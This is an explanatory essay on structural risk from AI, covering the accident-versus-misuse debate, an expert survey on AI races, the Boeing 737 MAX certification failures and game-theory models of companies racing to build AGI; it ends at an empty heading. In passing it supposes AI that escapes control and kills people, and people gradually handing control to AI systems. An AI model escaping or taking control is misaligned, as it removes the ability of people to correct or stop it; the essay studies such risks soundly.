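# Structural risks from advanced AI: how it can amplify bad incentives and weaken the institutions that govern it

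## What makes a risk structural

A risk is structural when it comes from the incentives and institutions around a technology and changing one actor's behaviour would barely reduce it. Harm can occur even when the technology works as designed and nobody sets out to abuse it. Climate change is the usual comparison. Coal-fired power stations worked as designed, hardly anyone who burned coal meant to warm the planet, and an owner who shut one plant would have made almost no difference.

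Concern about structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) centres on general-purpose models and the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable of them. These companies compete with one another. Governments see AI as a source of military and economic strength and want their own countries' companies to lead. The agencies, courts and legislatures that might restrain these companies and governments often lack the staff and technical knowledge to do so. The fear is that this arrangement could cause harm even with decent people in every post.

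Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because they thought analysts were sorting the dangers of AI into too few categories. One was misuse risk, the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, as when a forger makes a fake video of a politician or an attacker turns a self-navigating drone into a bomb. The other was accident risk, the possibility that an AI system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. People who think about misuse look for ways to keep dangerous tools from bad actors, while those who think about accidents try to make systems more reliable and easier to understand.

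Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to keep both ideas, but objected that they focus attention on the last link in a chain of causes, the person who abused the tool or the machine that failed, when there are often many earlier links at which a government could step in. They proposed adding a structural perspective on how a technology shapes the setting in which people compete and make decisions, and how that setting shapes the technology.

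The influence between AI and structure runs in both directions. They describe AI's effect on structure as a change in the surroundings that puts even competent and well-meaning people under pressure to make costly or risky choices. Markets may move towards monopoly because AI favours large firms, privacy may shrink because personal data become easier to collect and sell, and nuclear deterrence may weaken if AI helps one state to find another's hidden missiles. Structure also affects AI, because existing markets, careers and rivalries push the people who build and use it towards dangerous choices.

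### Two examples and a test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War to show how a technology can alter its surroundings. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war. Armies travelled by train on interlocking schedules, so a government in a crisis had to decide quickly whether to mobilise everything or nothing. Preparing for defence required much the same steps as preparing to attack, and neighbouring states had to guess which a government intended. On this account, the railways contributed to the war without being misused or breaking down. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

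Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the opposite direction with a fatal crash. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death an ordinary accident. But by their account, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

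A risk is structural to the extent that changing any one actor's behavior, motives or tools would do little to reduce it. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse imagines the criminal with other motives or without the tool, and someone who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more patient engineer. Either change would make the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

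If the railway interpretation of the summer of 1914 is right, a more cautious minister in one capital would have changed little. His country's railway timetables and those of its neighbours would have been the same, and he would still have had to choose between mobilising everything and falling behind. Historians who hold that one government wanted the war will say that different leaders there would have prevented it, and on that reading 1914 does not count as a structural case.

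In the Uber case, the test gives different answers for the death and for the level of risk. One engineer who insisted on keeping the brake on could well have saved the pedestrian's life, but the next engineer would have faced the same chief executive and the same rivals. The answer also depends on who counts as an actor. A chief executive who promised to keep the unit open would have removed the career pressure but not the market pressure. Whether a risk is structural is therefore a matter of degree, and the test gives a clear answer only once somebody has specified which actor may change and whether the question is about one event or the rate of such events.

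Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that more and better engineers might have helped Uber, but that somebody also had to change the pressures on the company. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this by setting rules and liability for every competitor at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that the biggest obstacle in practice tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. Between countries, there is no authority above the competitors to set such rules.

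### Races, concentration and weakened oversight

Two ideas from economics help explain why such pressures last even when everyone can see them. An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who chose the action, such as the factory smoke that neighbours breathe. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. For example, a fishing boat that catches less to preserve the stock leaves more fish for the other boats to take.

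AI development has both features, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts. A company that slows down to make its models safer falls behind its competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large. One expert described the extreme case of this externality as "privatized profits but socialized harms": a company stands to gain trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the whole economy, but it will not pay for the deaths if the same AI escapes control and kills people everywhere.

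These conditions lead directly to competitive races. Each competitor cuts safety or other protections because rivals do or might, resulting in a race to the bottom. Economists have modelled this process formally, and officials also know the reasoning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. This may be restraint, but if officials on the other side reason the same way, each country will hold back only as long as it trusts the other to do so.

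Power concentration, in which a few people or organizations gain economic, political or military control, works more slowly. The companies that build the strongest models are well placed to collect the gains, which they can spend on more computing power and political influence to help them stay ahead. The structural claim is that repeated, ordinary commercial success might be enough to concentrate power, even if nobody plans a takeover.

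Oversight erodes when the people who should check a technology lose the means or the will to do so. Kilian (2024) observes in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* that journalists and watchdogs often lack the access or expertise to examine advanced AI models, especially military ones. Oversight can also erode through regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. For example, bank inspectors might go easy on banks because they hope to work for them later.

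These mechanisms reinforce one another. Kilian argues that a government rushing to win an AI race has little choice but to buy from the leading companies, which strengthens them and makes the state depend on them. Kilian calls this a subtle form of "state capture". Unlike in the bank inspectorate's case, a whole government can slip into it without anyone having a corrupt motive. Saeri and colleagues similarly describe how competition tempts companies to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and public authorities, the two groups that the experts held most responsible for safety, could therefore weaken together when each should make up for the other's failings.

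### Is the category any use?

Most critics of the category share the worry behind it. Their most common complaint is that almost every harm, even a burglary or a botched surgery, has structural causes if one looks far enough back. Calling a risk structural therefore does little to distinguish it from other risks.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Whittlestone argue that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, including risks that others classify as accident or misuse. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures would, but not what share of the danger from AI is structural. They leave room for a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided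 that whoever uses it acknowledges that its boundaries are vague.

This puts them at odds with Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). Krueger believes that the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk", the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) from AI is structural, "like climate change". On Clarke and Whittlestone's view, this claim has no definite meaning until Krueger says how to count. Clarke later became even more sceptical, and told a reader that the scheme was mostly an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. Things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture, and nobody can say what it means for a case to be "mostly" one of them.

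That concession probably goes too far. Some scenarios involve no bad intent and little or no incompetence, so they need a third term. Clarke and Whittlestone had described one themselves, in which capable and well-meaning people hand control to AI systems step by step because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who argued with Krueger under the post, gave another, in which two countries at war each order their AI to win and the crossfire kills everyone. Byrnes defended the word "accident" at length but agreed that neither "accident" nor "misuse" covers this case. Later work also keeps the distinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat competitive deployment and organisational failure as separate pathways to catastrophe, alongside misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They also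 caution that evidence for one step of a pathway is not evidence for the whole pathway, which applies to every account of structural risk.

Krueger makes a different complaint, that dividing all risks into accidents and misuse misplaces blame. Calling a disaster an accident, Krueger argues, excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse implies that someone intended the harm, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and many people will accept some risk to the world for a large personal gain.

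Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the terms have the opposite effect. He argued that people called the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blamed Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that the system is at fault and no particular person or organisation is. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric, but maintained that people who hear "accident" conclude that developers only need to take more care, and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

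Both seem to be right, because who deserves blame is a separate question from what would reduce the risk. A reader of Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested that lawyers already have a good scale for blame. It runs from intent, through side effects the person knew would follow, to recklessness (the person knew there was a chance), negligence (the person should have known) and true accident (nobody could have expected it). If the Uber engineers understood that a car without its emergency brake was more likely to hit someone, they belong near recklessness, but they may still have acted under pressures that would have pushed their replacements the same way. Structural explanations do become an excuse when a company offers them instead of answering who is to blame, and Shah's warning applies in those cases.

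Kilian has tried to define the category more precisely by asking what comes first in the chain of causes. Antecedent structural causes are norms and pressures that precede the hazard. For example, a company releases a poorly tested model because a rival is close behind, or programmers follow their custom of publishing their work, and a powerful model reaches hostile states and criminals on the same day as everyone else. With antecedent AI system causes, the new capability comes first and changes what people can do, as when a model helps someone without training to design a weapon. So far, this roughly matches Clarke and Whittlestone's earlier division between AI risks with structural causes and other risks that AI helps to cause.

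Kilian adds the deleterious feedback loop, in which effects strengthen their causes. Companies hurry to stay ahead, and governments worried about national security invest public money, which speeds up the companies. Rival states then respond in kind. One of Kilian's examples is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In this account, distrust of China led to the restrictions, which then intensified the rivalry behind them by creating a black market in chips and spurring China to develop its own.

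The scheme only partly succeeds at sorting cases. Kilian concedes that the order of causes is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so loops seem to be a matter of degree rather than a separate class. The scheme's main value is practical, because it shows that a measure that works on one link of a loop can aggravate the next, and that an official who looks only at the first effect will misjudge it. The counterfactual test alone would not reveal this, since it compares two situations at a single moment.

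### What experts expect

Nobody can directly measure how likely such risks are to end in disaster. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 people in 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel ranged from people who manage AI risk at financial firms to staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

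The survey covered 24 risks, and experts estimated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

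The 68 experts who rated competitive dynamics, the survey's name for races between companies or states, put the average probability of catastrophe at 16.6 per cent under business as usual and 7 per cent with pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues report a range of 14 to 17 per cent across competitive dynamics and governance failure, so the average for governance failure, which 155 experts rated, was about 14 per cent. With pragmatic efforts, that estimate fell below 10 per cent. The estimate for power centralisation fell only from 18 to 11 per cent.

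So the panel seems to have thought races easier to control than concentration. One expert argued that AI companies could control races with only "a little bit of coordination", by agreeing on minimum standards and using a jointly owned insurer to insure and police one another. That is a real argument against the more pessimistic accounts of collective action, though the same expert was less sure about rivalry between states. However, the gap between the two falls is weak evidence, because different and fairly small groups rated the two risks. The survey also never specified the pragmatic efforts, so each expert could imagine a different package.

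The percentages need to be read with caution because they summarise the beliefs of specialists in AI risk, many of whom volunteered and may worry more than their peers do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but these are hard to compare with the specialists' figures because the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths. The specialists also gave their answers in late 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

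Because the boundary of structural risk is vague, the same harm can count under several risks. Several panellists explained that they rated competitive dynamics or governance failure as severe because these lead to other harms on the list. If a company rushes to release a model that helps someone make a weapon, the deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and governance failure. The 24 figures therefore cannot be added together, and none of them shows how many deaths a slower race would prevent. The researchers also did not ask which measures would work.

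Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the survey results on an online forum, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how different the probabilities would have been if the question had covered all sources of risk, not just AI. Grilo suggested that if they had been about the same, AI may not have raised these risks, but only become associated with them as it enters everything else. The survey did not include this comparison, so its figures cannot show whether AI has raised the risks.

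## How a product race weakened the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX provides evidence of what happened in a product race, whereas surveys record only what specialists expect from one. Investigators read Boeing's emails and questioned its managers after two of the airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had developed the aircraft in a hurry to match a rival. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that must certify an aircraft before airlines may fly it, had left most of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

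The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. But its main findings about certification match those of *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities.

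### The threat from Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent greater fuel efficiency. Boeing's managers were not worried at first. James Albaugh, who ran the commercial aircraft business, told employees in January 2011 that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to bring out an entirely new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

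That spring the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus, and Boeing had to offer something similar soon or lose the business. One industry analyst estimated that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and putting new engines on the old one would cost about $3 billion. Boeing chose new engines. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and pledged to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them the future 737 MAX.

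Updating an existing aircraft was not improper, and Airbus had done the same. But Boeing now had to fit modern engines to a 1960s design on a schedule that Airbus had largely set. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 they saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics.

### MCAS and simulator training

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward on the wings to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when the nose points steeply upwards relative to the oncoming air. In one mandatory FAA test manoeuvre, pilots felt the control column slacken where the rules require smooth resistance.

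Boeing's engineers considered small metal vanes on the wings, found them inadequate and used software instead. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down whenever a sensor indicated a high angle of attack. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

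Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator, which takes airlines time and money. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The discount was a modest share of Boeing's profit, which the ratings agency Moody's put at $12 million to $15 million per aircraft. Being able to sell the MAX as needing no simulator training was probably worth more to Boeing than avoiding the penalty, since every airline that already flew 737s would save on training.

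The training goal affected the engineering. In 2013 managers rejected a computer-based check on the aircraft's measured speed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. The same year, employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. This description was technically accurate, but it gave the FAA less reason to examine MCAS closely.

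### Why the FAA delegated the work

Under delegated oversight, a regulator lets the company it regulates do part of the checking. The FAA has used this approach for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere use it too. A manufacturer's engineers know their product better than any visiting inspector, and this advantage has grown as aircraft have become more complex. Delegation also lets the FAA approve more designs with its limited staff. Company employees were meant to check familiar, low-risk parts, while the FAA checked anything new or critical to safety.

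Congress and the industry wanted more delegation. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. The FAA set up a committee, co-chaired by one of its managers and a Boeing employee who worked on delegation, and expanded delegation on the committee's advice. Unions warned that the agency already had too few engineers to supervise the company employees who did checks on its behalf. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, they wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with money at stake will always judge its own compliance correctly. The House committee called the outcome regulatory capture.

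The FAA had also changed how it delegated work. It used to appoint individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Between 2005 and 2009 it moved to a system in which Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 of its own employees as "authorised representatives" who acted on the FAA's behalf. Boeing managers now stood between these representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly because the agency wanted to field fewer questions.

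The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, only six of them senior. There were more than 60 Boeing representatives for every FAA engineer. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, including work on MCAS safety documents that it had first kept for itself.

### What the FAA did not learn

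In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. In 2016 a representative asked how repeated MCAS activation and false sensor readings would affect pilots. Colleagues largely dismissed the concern, and the FAA never heard about it.

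The most damaging gap in the FAA's knowledge opened in March 2016, when two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

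The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS was also fragmented inside the FAA, with separate groups receiving only parts of it. It concluded that FAA specialists who had all the facts would probably have asked for a formal analysis, which would have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. Boeing replied to the committee that its employees had told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and had called it new. This is compatible with the review's finding, because officials could have known that MCAS existed without knowing how powerful it had become.

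A 2016 Boeing survey suggests why representatives might have kept quiet. Among respondents, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An extra pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings but did not record that the crew had cut the power. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, operating as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died in the recovery effort.

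On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed three days after the crash.

Poor maintenance contributed to the first crash. Indonesian investigators found that photographs supposedly documenting the sensor's installation showed a different aircraft, and the FAA later closed the Florida firm that had rebuilt the sensor. But the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its last flight. The common factor was a design in which one bad sensor could make the software counteract the pilots' commands.

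### Reforms and the return of delegation

Boeing kept trying to influence its regulator after the crashes. A Senate Commerce Committee inquiry found that, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that, like MCAS, move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the employees a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and managers may not interfere with their work.

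The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after the end of 2022. The 737 family lacks one, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the original MAX would cost too much. When two later MAX versions were going to miss the deadline, Congress lifted the deadline in exchange for other safety improvements across the fleet. The FAA certified one of those versions, the MAX 10, in October 2026, which triggered new safety requirements for the other MAX models (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

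In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing workers had opened the plug for a repair and left out four bolts when they closed it. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers, and also faulted the FAA's oversight. The 2020 reforms had dealt mainly with design, but this was a production failure. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the MAX factory, had warned about production pressure there in 2018. By his account, when he told the general manager that the military would halt work over such problems, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

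Boeing has since regained one of its delegated powers, certifying that each finished aircraft is airworthy, which is separate from approving a design. The FAA had taken this work back for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, according to Funk (2026) in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks and reached similar findings. In July 2026, the FAA returned the work to Boeing in full after what Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, describes as an eight-month safety review. The head of the FAA argued that government inspectors could now look for defects earlier in production.

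The weekly comparison is better evidence than the FAA had in 2016, but Boeing's inspectors knew that the agency was watching. The comparison also does not show how Boeing's representatives would handle another novel system under a tight deadline.

### People or pressures

A competing view is that the crashes happened because particular people withheld information, and that blaming structural causes excuses them. Plenty of evidence supports this view. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that a standard alert, which warns pilots when the two sensors disagree, did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the fault in 2020, kept delivering aircraft, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

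In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, in return for deferred prosecution. Prosecutors charged only one person, Forkner. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

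After the door-plug accident, the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected that deal in December 2024. The department then reached a new settlement without a guilty plea, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

The acquittal means only that prosecutors failed to prove a crime by one man, but it is consistent with other evidence that knowledge inside Boeing was scattered. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

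The result of the structural test depends on which actor it is applied to. Replacing one authorised representative would probably have changed little, since at least four knew about the simulator test and apparently none reported it. But one different decision by Boeing, to have MCAS compare both sensors as it later did, would very probably have prevented the two crashes. If the whole company counts as one actor, the crashes were therefore not structural.

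The evidence on the rate of such failures is mixed. Boeing's 787 was an all-new design with its own programme managers, yet battery fires grounded it worldwide in 2013, and investigators found that the FAA had missed a flaw in Boeing's safety assessment. The FAA's procedures themselves also look deficient. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS arose even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process.

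Delegation has also coexisted with a good safety record. Four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The House committee examined delegation only at Boeing, so it could not separate the effects of delegation from those of Boeing's own habits. Delegation may be tolerable when a company is not in a hurry, in which case the main danger would be combining it with a product race.

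### The comparison with AI companies

Like Boeing, frontier AI companies know far more about their products than any official does. A regulator with few engineers will be tempted to let them do the checking, for the same reasons the FAA let Boeing do it. The MAX case suggests that the regulator should worry less about the checkers' skill than about whom they answer to and which results they must report. Boeing's representatives spotted several of the problems, but their warnings stayed inside the company. One proposed response is to place outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, in AI companies with roughly the access an employee has. AI companies also face similar competitive pressure, since a rival's launch can upset their plans as quickly as the A320neo upset Boeing's.

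Aviation has a mature safety science. The FAA could say how fast a pilot should react, and investigators could trace a crash to a sensor. AI developers have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to behave dangerously, so an employee who checked models for a regulator would have fewer firm standards to cite against an impatient manager. The FAA could also refuse a certificate and ground every MAX in the country, whereas AI companies need no comparable licence from a US agency to release a model. Two similar crashes in five months were impossible to ignore, but harm from AI may be spread across many people or be hard to trace to a model. If so, nothing would force a regulator to revisit its mistakes.

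One company's restraint may also reduce risk less in the AI race than it would have in the aircraft race. If Boeing had taken longer and lost orders, more passengers would have flown on Airbus aircraft, and there is no reason to think they would have been in greater danger. But when an AI company holds back a risky model, a rival may soon release one with the same risks. In that respect, the AI race fits the definition of a structural risk better than the 737 MAX case does.

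## Economic models of the race between AI companies

Whether a company should hold back depends on how its rivals will respond, and economists use game theory to study such choices. They write down each competitor's options and rewards, then look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Economists can use such a model to work out what would have to be true for competition to become a race to the bottom, and which remedies would work in that case, but not to establish that AI companies are racing or how dangerous their products are.

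### Cutting safety to finish first

Most of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

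A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but this hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that value is above 1.

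With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is therefore 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. More teams raise the danger because each is less likely to win. Each team then has less to lose by skimping on precautions, while skimping improves its odds of winning as much as before. With two teams, halving the enmity to e = 0.5 removes the risk entirely.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about capabilities, which usually raises the danger. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk when neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both know both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

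Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that all teams choose once, at the same time. This rules out any restraint that depends on observing rivals, such as slowing down when a rival does.

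### More companies, same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

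They also find that above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. Dziuda explains why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so once the others are racing, it may as well join and hope to win. This would explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, without assuming that they are lying. It would also give them a selfish reason to want regulation, since limiting every company would reduce the pressure on each to race.

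Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on how many companies are competing. When there are few, extra resources may make AGI safer because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Restricting computing power in such a market could therefore make AGI less safe.

Both models imply that fewer competitors would be better, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. This remedy for racing would concentrate power further, a harm that neither model includes.

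### When companies can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking companies could slow down without a government forcing them to. Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, these companies watch each other and can change their speed at any time to any value from 0 to 1. A company's capability is the total of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading company's capability.

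A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. Both companies share the same hazard, which is the rate at which disasters occur. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

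Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both companies always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they slow down so that safety can keep up. Suppose the companies start level, exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. Let the discount rate r be 0.2 a year, so that each year of waiting cuts a profit's present value by nearly a fifth, with g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1.

If both companies pace, their capabilities rise at half speed and their profits grow at a rate of 0.05 a year. With profits starting at 1 and a discount rate of 0.2, pacing is worth 1/(0.2 − 0.05), or about 6.7. If both race forever, profits grow at 0.1, but the hazard rate of a disaster, λ, adds to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(0.1 + λ). With no hazard, that would be 10. Pacing is worth more than racing once λ exceeds 0.05, roughly a one in twenty chance of disaster each year.

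This joint comparison gives the lower of the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 here. Below that, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing from a level start is not. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, depends on α itself, not just on α − β. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, it is 0.15. Between 0.05 and 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 0.15, only pacing is an equilibrium of the two.

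The cutoffs differ because a company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both companies slow, each gives up growth from its own progress but avoids the damage from its rival's, so the net loss depends on α − β. A company that slows alone gives up the full α and still suffers the damage from its rival's progress. Slowing alone also reduces the hazard only if the company is ahead, because the hazard depends on the frontier, which a company that is level or behind cannot hold back. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough that a leader prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

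At a hazard of 0.1, between the cutoffs, pacing is worth 6.7 to each company and racing only 5. Both would like to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Since the problem is trust, a credible agreement might solve it without penalties. Below the lower cutoff, an agreement would be useless because the companies are better off racing. Racing might still leave the public worse off, since the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society. If they do not, only an outside rule could slow them when the hazard is this low.

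Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.02 and 0.06, because companies that pace themselves then give up less growth. But pacing may not be achievable if capabilities are already far above the threshold. Existing models remain dangerous during a pause, so a leader would have to give up growth for a long time while still facing the danger, and it may prefer to keep racing.

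### Hidden progress

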